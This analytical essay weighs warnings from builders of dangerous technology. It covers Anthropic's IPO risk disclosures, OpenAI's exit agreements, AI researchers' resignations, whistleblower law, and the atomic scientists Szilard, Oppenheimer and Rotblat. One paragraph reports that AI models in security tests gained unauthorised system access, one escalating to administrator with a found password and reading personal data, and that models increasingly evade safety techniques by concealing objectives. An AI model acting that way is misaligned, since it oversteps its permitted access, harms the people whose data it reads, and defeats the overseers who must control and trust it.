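The charge is that alarm is meant to impress investors, and Anthropic has now had to describe its risks to them under legal liability. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares. In the document, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

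The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in it, more than four times as many as in the risk section of Meta's filing. Anthropic attaches conditions to its famous warning, tying the danger to systems that lack sufficient safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or allow them a high degree of autonomy. The company also avoids saying how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company as saying that concerns have come from "both within our organization" and from outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry.

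Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (govinfo, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*), people who bought shares can sue every director and everyone who signed the registration statement if, when it took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one it should have included. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. A company's officers therefore have a stronger personal reason to check a prospectus than a blog post.

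The law puts more pressure on a company to mention a risk than to keep it in proportion. Investors could sue Anthropic if it left out a danger that then wiped out the value of its shares, but nobody would lose anything if it mentioned a danger that never arrived. *Top 10 Practice Tips*, a guide for lawyers by Gelfond, Wechsler and Cohen, describes risk factors as "a substantial mitigating factor in any lawsuit" against a company whose shares do badly. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise listing extinction as a risk even if every executive thought it absurd. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of making the statement without believing it is fairly high, so the statement is weak evidence of belief.

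Liability would also have no force if AI killed everyone, because no shareholders would be left to sue. State of AI observes that the whole system assumes the worst outcome is financial.

Long lists of dangers are normal in IPO filings, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The SEC has tried to discourage them because, according to JD Supra, it was concerned that risk sections had become long and generic. The current rule, reprinted by the National Law Review, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company and places any such risks at the end of the section. Readers skim boilerplate because it would be there whatever the facts were. Extinction is hardly a generic risk, and Mills writes that no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes. But if other AI companies copy the sentence about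 extinction when they sell shares, it will become boilerplate too.

The specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator and then read an individual's personal information. The company added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further admissions, that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It is much easier to prove in court that a claim about past events is false than to prove the same of a claim about what might happen, so readers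 have better reason to trust the account of the password than the warning about human extinction.

After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. It presents the power of its models directly, through a plan for AI that speeds up the building of better AI. This makes the advertising theory less plausible, because a prospectus is the obvious place for a sales pitch, and a company that can boast openly to investors doesn't need to boast through warnings. The restraint could also come from lawyers, and it doesn't support the idea that Anthropic is more frank when money is at stake.

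The sale went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50. Big Technology had expected the September warnings to reduce enthusiasm for the offering, but any such effect was small. The offering's success also doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers, because investors had plenty of ordinary reasons to buy, including Anthropic's enormous revenue growth.

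On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow the general pace of progress only together with the rest of the industry. The two positions conflict only if Anthropic has to choose between safety and keeping up, and its new shareholders would then see which one it meant.

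### Frightening people about the bomb

The atomic scientists had nothing to sell, but some of them used fear deliberately. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had led research on separating uranium for the bomb, published an article called "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's* in January 1946. "I write this to frighten you," he told readers, adding that all the scientists he knew were frightened too. Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin*, later described the movement's aim as saving civilisation by scaring people into being rational. Urey's openness makes it hard to accuse him of manipulation, but he could still have been exaggerating. Two well-informed men soon argued that scientists like him were doing so.

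Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer and a celebrated advocate of air power, inspected Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the War Department. In "Atomic Bomb Hysteria", published in *Reader's Digest* in February 1946, he argued that flimsy wooden houses and fire accounted for most of the destruction. He wrote that about 200 ordinary bombers carrying incendiaries could have done the same to Hiroshima, and that in New York or Chicago the bomb would have done no more damage than a single ten-ton explosive.

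His first estimate was good. Later that year the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, calculated that matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 220 bombers with conventional weapons. That was hardly reassuring, since a single aircraft had done the damage. His claim about American cities was badly wrong. The Hiroshima bomb had exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, and the survey concluded that most buildings in American cities could not withstand such a bomb exploding a mile or more away.

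P. M. S. Blackett was a more formidable critic. He was a British physicist who had sat on the wartime committee that told his government an atomic bomb was feasible, and he won the Nobel Prize in 1948, the year he published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*. He accepted what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but argued that bombs of the existing kind would not quickly defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. Germany had kept fighting under more than a million tons of ordinary bombs, and he estimated that an attacker would need hundreds of atomic bombs to do comparable harm.

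American officers secretly reached much the same conclusion. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, and judged that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Blackett was right about the weapons of 1948, when the United States had only about 50 of them. But his argument depended on their limited power and number, and both soon grew. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and by 1960 it had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons. Urey and his colleagues, who were warning about where the technology would lead, were more accurate about the next 15 years.

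The atomic scientists did much worse at predicting the political consequences. The movement's best-known book, to which Urey contributed, was called *One World or None*, and many members believed that only some form of world government could prevent a nuclear war. Eighty years later, there has been no world government and no nuclear war. An estimate of 10% a year for the chance of nuclear war has been refuted, because the odds against avoiding one for 80 years would be more than 4,000 to 1. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long is about 45%, so the absence of war doesn't show that people were wrong to fear a risk of that size.

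## What it costs a builder to speak

When Urey told magazine readers in 1946 that he was frightened, he kept his professorship and his fame. Other builders have risked their savings, their careers or their access to secret work. Taking such a risk is evidence that the speaker is sincere, though not that the danger is real. The strength of that evidence depends much more on the loss the speaker expected when deciding to speak than on what happened afterwards.

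The table ranks forms of warning roughly by that expected loss, from smallest to largest. Many employees at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs, after a set period of work.

| Form of warning | What the speaker risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter the employer endorses | Almost nothing | Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
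| Talking to a reporter anonymously | The job, if the employer finds out | Laboratory insiders, 2026 |
| Speaking by name while employed | Promotion, influence, perhaps the job | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 |
| Resigning before equity vests | Future pay and promised equity | Jacob Coxon, 2026 |
| Refusing an exit agreement | Equity the speaker has already earned | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 |
| Opposing official weapons policy | Security clearance and government career | J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1949 to 1954 |
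| Publishing classified material | Prison | What the Army threatened Szilard with in 1945 |

The order is approximate, because a junior employee with a mortgage may risk more by speaking to a reporter than a rich colleague does by resigning.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, published by Pixel Envy, quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach. People who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity. Piper's second article, reposted by North County Cruisers, explains that this was a strong threat because equity often made up most of what an OpenAI employee expected to earn, and employees assumed the company could no more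 take back vested equity than reclaim their salary.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article appeared. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then obtained company documents. One of them, a termination letter quoted by the blogger Hasnain, required anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed the letter, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it only about a month before. Gizmodo took Altman's signature on some of the leaked documents as a sign that he had known about the provision.

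A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. He made the declaration when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but a deliberate falsehood in a court declaration can be a crime.

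Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him, so his refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to publish its secrets.

OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May, within a week of Piper's first article. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. He could not have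 known that he would keep it when he refused to sign, so his refusal is as good a sign of sincerity as if he had lost the money.

Because the agreements punished criticism and allowed praise, they also distorted what outsiders heard. Before May 2024, outsiders could learn almost nothing about what a former OpenAI employee thought from that person's silence, and praise deserved less weight than it seemed to. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements, though without threatening vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

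### From anonymous signatures to an endorsed letter

Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, which appeared on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of any laboratory to sign by name. The New York Times, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, described a group of OpenAI insiders who accused the company of putting profits and growth first.

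The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that their employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
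- to let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would have left employees to judge when the other channels had failed.

People who warn anonymously risk less, so their warning is weaker evidence that they are sincere, and outsiders cannot check their record. But they also have less reason to exaggerate, because they cannot become famous for the warning. The missing names are also evidence that people at OpenAI expected to suffer for signing, even though the company had by then promised not to touch their equity.

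Signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 was far safer than signing the 2024 letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their employees who signed after the endorsement took almost no risk and may have found it more awkward to refuse. The endorsement did not protect signatories at Google and Meta. Employers also had much less reason to resent the 2026 letter, because it asked governments to help slow every company at once, whereas the 2024 letter asked employers to give up a power over their own staff. The later letter had more than 80 times as many signatories, but a signature from an employee of an endorsing company is weaker evidence of how strongly that person believes in the danger.

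Some insiders prefer to speak privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". It admits that such vague warnings are impossible to verify, but argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. Reporters can confirm where an anonymous source works, but readers have to trust that they did, and trust their choice of which remarks to print.

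### Coxon's resignation and the filmed testimonies

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic in September 2026. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He was never primarily a safety researcher, so there is less reason to suspect him than most of having joined the industry already convinced of the danger.

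He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six months before any equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. If he had waited two more months, he would have owned some equity at about the time the shares began trading. The amount he gave up is not public. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

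Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, which could look like a motive to hurt Anthropic, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and so put his own holding at some risk. Taking that risk doesn't make his evidence more specific, however. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people at Anthropic justify going faster.

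Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in his job. Anthropic had been warning about the same danger for years and could hardly fire him for repeating the warning, so agreeing probably harmed him less than it would have at a company that denied the risk. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was more awkward for the company, which makes it better evidence.

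Later that month, other employees described similar fears on camera, under their own names. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former laboratory staff for a website called frominside.ai and shared the videos first with Reuters, whose report appeared in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The speakers said their concerns were sincere and not marketing. Nanda, who was still at DeepMind two years after signing the "Right to Warn" letter, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the laboratories as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Speakers also said the laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, employees who voice their worries can lose influence and be promoted more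 slowly, even if no one openly punishes them.

Palisade acknowledges that its speakers are not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The only speaker from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who later founded Palisade. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

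Survey respondents have no employer to fear or audience to impress, so their answers are a useful comparison. SMARTmania cites an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, in which 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10% and the mean 18%. The question was broader than Nanda's estimate, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Still, the figures suggest that at least some who speak publicly are not much more alarmed than many of their colleagues are in private.

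### Whether speaking out pays

Besides book deals and podcast appearances, people who speak out can get jobs with groups that campaign against AI companies, so Big Technology calls speaking out "good marketing for the whistleblowers". It adds that these rewards do not invalidate the warnings. They do affect how much a sacrifice reveals. Suppose that C is what the speaker expects to lose, R is what the speaker expects to gain in money and attention, and V is the value to the speaker of alerting people to a danger they believe in. Someone who believes the warning will give it if

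R + V > C

For a speaker who doesn't believe the warning, V is zero, so they will give it only if R > C. Listeners therefore learn most from a warning when C is clearly greater than R. In the earlier example, a warning from a speaker who loses by speaking raised the listener's estimate from 10% to about 28%. If rewards raised an insincere person's chance of warning from 1% to 10%, the same warning would raise the estimate only to about 17%.

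Several people who left OpenAI have done well. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, and Rosie Campbell, who left in 2024, became managing director of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems have moral status. By October 2026, a month after he resigned, Coxon was proposing rules for New York City, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has done best financially. He says he was dismissed partly because he had shared a memo about poor security with the board, while the company says his concerns did not lead to his departure. He then wrote a widely read essay on the future of AI and started an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. But he makes his money from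 the fund by betting on AI's growth, not by campaigning against the laboratories.

Other people gained little from attention. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, said he wanted to "become invisible for a period of time", and TheWrap found that he had not posted since. People who leave a company can also remain financially tied to it. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that equity he had earned but could not sell was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and a source of stress. Ho left to start a company, not to protest, but anyone in his position would hesitate to attack OpenAI publicly.

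These cases are poor evidence of what usually happens to people who speak out, because journalists follow those who become prominent and lose track of the rest. A fair test would compare employees who spoke out with similar colleagues who stayed or left quietly, and nobody appears to have done one. Almost any capable AI researcher can find well-paid work, so having a job afterwards does not show that speaking out cost them nothing. A better measure is how their earnings compare with the pay and equity they would have received by staying.

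A public resignation becomes a weaker sign of sincerity as its rewards become more familiar, unless the speaker also gives up more. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he had few examples to suggest that refusing might help his career. Coxon had two years of such examples, and the next person to resign will know that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views.

### What whistleblower law protects

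American employers can generally fire a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and most whistleblower laws protect only people who report suspected lawbreaking. The "Right to Warn" signatories pointed out that these laws don't protect people who warn about many of the dangers of AI, because no law yet covers those dangers.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees of frontier developers who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee does not have to show that the company broke a law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal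 channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

The protection is still narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. A post on X or an interview does not qualify. Coxon's warning would probably have met none of the requirements, since he worked on pretraining, addressed the public, and described a danger he expected rather than one he had seen his employer create.

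SB 53 also lets the state fine the largest developers if they do not follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who sees the company skip a test that its framework requires can therefore report a breach of law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects all employees who do that. Another state law forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which may protect someone who signs a petition for new legislation.

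Federal law offers less protection. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would have protected people who reported substantial dangers from AI even if no rule had been broken. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Existing federal laws protect people who report particular offences. Employees of listed companies, for example, can report suspected fraud on shareholders, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when its shares began trading in November 2026. It would help someone who believed the company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not someone who thought the company had described the tests honestly and the models were still too dangerous.

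Legal protection would probably help listeners, even though it makes warnings less risky to give and therefore slightly weaker as evidence. Suppose protection raises the chance that a worried employee speaks from 30% to 90%, and the chance that an unworried one does from 1% to 5%. A warning then raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 27%, almost as much as it would without protection. Silence lowers the estimate to about 4%, compared with 8% without protection, because most worried employees would have spoken. A regulator who receives a protected report can also demand the documents and check whether the employee is right.

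### Secrecy and the handling of Szilard

The government could imprison the atomic scientists, and Szilard came close to being interned before he had warned anyone about using the bomb. In October 1942 General Groves drafted a letter calling him an enemy alien and asking for his internment for the rest of the war, but Stimson, the Secretary of War, did not sign it. Army agents then followed Szilard, and when they found nothing, Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results".

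Officials already distrusted Szilard when he circulated his petition in July 1945, so he was taking a serious risk. He kept within the rules by addressing the President and showing the text only to people on the project. After Hiroshima he asked to publish it. The Army classified the petition as secret and warned him that he could lose his job and be prosecuted under the Espionage Act if he published it. The petition contains no technical secrets, so the Army was using secrecy to suppress an embarrassing disagreement. In 1946 Groves blocked Szilard from further employment on atomic work. He stayed at the University of Chicago and turned to biology.

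The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the scientists had campaigned for, put civilians in charge of atomic energy but kept heavy penalties for disclosing secrets. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death. Scientists could still give their opinions about an arms race, but they risked prison if they used secret figures to support them.

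### Condon and Oppenheimer

Edward Condon left Los Alamos in 1943 after six weeks, partly because he objected to Groves's rules against sharing information between departments. In March 1948, when he was director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, the House Un-American Activities Committee attacked him in a report that cited his contacts with people it suspected of Soviet sympathies or spying. The committee published the report without giving him a hearing. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him only days earlier, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July.

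President Truman refused to give Congress Condon's loyalty file, and many scientists defended Condon, but his troubles continued after he was cleared. In 1951 he left for a better-paid post at the Corning Glass Works. In 1954 the Navy restored his clearance, then suspended it again within months. He stopped contesting the suspension and resigned as Corning's research director. His work for civilian control had made him enemies, but he was also an outspoken liberal with many foreign contacts, so it is hard to say how much of this was punishment for his views on the bomb.

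Oppenheimer had more influence to lose. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, which in October 1949 secretly advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the commission sent him a list of charges.

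Nearly all of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives, his donations to left-wing causes, and his conduct in 1943, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he was slow to report the conversation and then lied to security officers about it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

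A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. His lawyers lacked clearance to see some of the evidence, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with them. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel more secure if public matters "would rest in other hands", though he did not call Oppenheimer disloyal. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, citing his associations and defects of character, not his advice about the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official account of the atomic bomb in 1945, dissented.

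Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier was a breach of security, and a government may reasonably refuse secrets to an adviser who deceived its officers. But the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the lie when it reviewed his file and cleared him in 1947. By 1954 he had also spent years opposing the hydrogen bomb's supporters and arguing for more openness about nuclear weapons. His advice probably helped bring about the hearing, even though the final decision does not rely on it.

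Oppenheimer's consulting contract would have expired the next day anyway, but losing his clearance did lasting damage to his position as an adviser. He could no longer read current secrets, and officials could not consult him about weapons, so his authority as an insider began to fade. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and many scientists came to see him as a martyr. The hearing did not show that he was wrong about the danger of an arms race.

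### The state and the employer

A company can take away an employee's salary and, as OpenAI threatened to do, equity the employee has already earned. It cannot easily drive someone out of the field, because competitors want the same skills. Markov and Leike both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and kept working on frontier models. A physicist who lost his clearance could not take his skills to a rival government without becoming a traitor. AI researchers could face something similar if governments classify more of their work, because a single agency could then bar them from that work at every company.

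The state often punished builders long after they spoke. The House committee published its report on Condon about a year and a half after Congress put civilians in charge of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer lost his clearance more than four years after he advised against the hydrogen bomb. In the winter of 1945, physicists were celebrities whom senators wanted to meet, and few physicists can have foreseen loyalty hearings. Their later punishment is therefore weak evidence that they were sincere when they first spoke. Szilard's petition is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he was already under suspicion when he wrote it.

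Employers are also easier to pressure than governments. OpenAI competes for staff and cares about its reputation, and it abandoned its exit terms six days after they became public. The Department of Energy, the commission's successor, did not annul the decision against Oppenheimer until December 2022, 55 years after his death.

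## Warning about a thing one helped to make

A builder may know a great deal, gain nothing from a warning and pay heavily for giving it, and some listeners will still object that the builder helped to create the danger. The usual word for this is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a harm by having helped to make it possible. It covers three separate complaints:

- blame: you helped to cause this, so you should keep quiet;
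- hypocrisy: you still do what you warn against, so you can't mean it;
- standing: you made the danger, so someone else should design the remedy.

Whether builders are to blame for a danger doesn't affect whether their warning about it is accurate. A driver who causes a crash may be right that the fuel tank is leaking, and bystanders would be foolish to ignore him just because he was at fault. Hypocrisy is a reason to doubt builders' sincerity, because what people do is evidence of what they believe. The complaint that builders lack standing is about who should decide what happens next, and it can be fair even when their warning is honest and true.

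### Sin, blood and credit

In the most famous confession by a builder, Oppenheimer wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". PSR Arizona's *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (2023) dates the remark to a book he published ten years after the war, but the book reprinted a lecture he gave in 1947.

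Oppenheimer's confession is more guarded in context than it sounds. He said that physicists had known sin only "in some sort of crude sense", and he was speaking for his profession rather than himself. He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but that work on radar would not have troubled physicists as deeply. The bomb had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals", and its use had mercilessly shown the inhumanity of modern war. He did not say that physicists should have refused to build it. Time nevertheless reported that he had "frankly admitted" science's sense of guilt.

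Some colleagues thought Oppenheimer was boasting. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, supposedly remarked that people sometimes confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. His exact words are uncertain, because the remark circulates in more than one version and its best-known source, a memoir by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, appeared in 1976, 19 years after von Neumann died. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Teller similarly called another of Oppenheimer's sayings an example of "the conceit of scientists", who in his view only find what is already there.

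Oppenheimer gave his critics some grounds for suspicion. He often said he did not want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but Physics Today observes that he was also frequently proud of his part in it. A listener who agrees with von Neumann should be wary of what Oppenheimer said about his own importance, but his vanity is not evidence about whether other countries could build bombs.

President Truman found such talk irritating, though much of the famous dialogue is doubtful. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the versions to their sources. Truman and Oppenheimer met on 25 October 1945, and the only other person present was Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. The earliest account is a memo of May 1946, in which Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the meeting wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. That December,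 Truman told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote in his journal that Truman claimed to have told Oppenheimer that the blood was on his own hands and "to let me worry about that".

In later versions, Truman offers Oppenheimer a handkerchief, or tells Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, never to bring him back. Truman mentioned no handkerchief in either of the 1946 accounts. Acheson told the story in 1969 as an eyewitness, but he had not been in the room. Oppenheimer may not have made a personal confession. In one version, which could go back to Oppenheimer himself, he says "we" have blood on our hands.

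Truman was contemptuous of Oppenheimer's confession, but he misjudged the danger himself. At the same meeting he asked when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. When Oppenheimer said that he did not know, Truman answered, "Never". The Soviet Union had one within four years. The "cry baby" memo was a covering note for a letter in which Oppenheimer argued against a planned test of atomic bombs on warships. Truman asked Acheson to read the letter and discuss it, but introduced it with a story about Oppenheimer's hands. In the letter, Oppenheimer wrote that any ship the bomb struck would obviously sink, and that laboratory experiments would reveal more about radiation at much less expense.

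### Hinton's excuse

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known admission of regret in AI when he left Google in 2023. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (*'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, 2023).

Hinton has said that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, and he was right to call this an excuse. If it cleared everyone who could use it, nobody would be responsible for anything that several people could have done. It is also only partly true of him, because he kept working on neural networks through years when most AI researchers thought them unpromising. Without him, the field would probably have arrived at the same place, but later. The excuse doesn't weaken his warning, though. If somebody else would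 have done the work, one scientist's refusal could not have removed the danger, which is a reason to want governments involved.

After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, Hinton told reporters that there are two kinds of regret. One is guilt over doing something a person knew at the time was wrong. The other, which he said he felt, is regret over something a person would do again in the same circumstances, although it may turn out badly. Metz reported that by 2023 Hinton had stopped giving his old answer to people who asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He used to paraphrase Oppenheimer, who said at his security hearing that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

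### Rotblat's departure, and those who stayed

It is hard to accuse Hinton of hypocrisy, because he had left the industry by the time he gave his main warnings. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at an even earlier stage, before there was a bomb. He was a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and he had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes what changed his mind.

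In March 1944 General Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat, writing four decades later, was sure of the meaning but not of the exact words. The remark shocked him because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

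Rotblat's departure warned nobody, because the chief of intelligence forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Security officers had a dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and the ban stood even after he proved that its details were invented. He told colleagues instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. The scientists who stayed in Chicago and signed Szilard's petition were less consistent than Rotblat, since they objected to the use of a weapon they had helped to make, but they put their objection on record while it might still have mattered. Demanding that builders leave before they speak may therefore lead to fewer warnings.

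Rotblat asked other scientists who had joined because they feared Germany why they did not leave when that fear ended. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were persuaded that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the question until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all three groups had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. He believed most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

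That is one man's impression of a large laboratory, drawn partly from conversations long afterward. At least one document from the time supports his point about curiosity. *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (Teller, 1983) reprints the July 1945 letter in which Teller declined to circulate Szilard's petition. "I worked because the problems interested me," he told Szilard, adding that he could not claim to have acted simply from duty.

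Rotblat did not claim to be morally better than those who stayed. He told The Independent that the bombing of Japan had left him feeling "angry rather than guilty", but he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. He moved into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

### The case for building while warning

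Most AI builders who warn about AI still work on it. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" of superhuman AI while running Anthropic, which Axios judged to have made the most powerful and popular AI system for business. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he wrote. The sentence omits who is handing over that power, and Anthropic is one of the companies doing so. Quartz wrote that the essay resembled a threat assessment but was also a "positioning statement" for Anthropic.

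Anthropic's briefest defence of this position is in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it called its strategy "a calculated bet". The argument assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. If so, a careful company that stays out only leaves the field to less careful ones. If it stays at the frontier, it can study the dangers of the most capable models directly, show competitors that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with the authority of a company that knows the technology. It has to sell its models to pay for this, because frontier research is extremely expensive.

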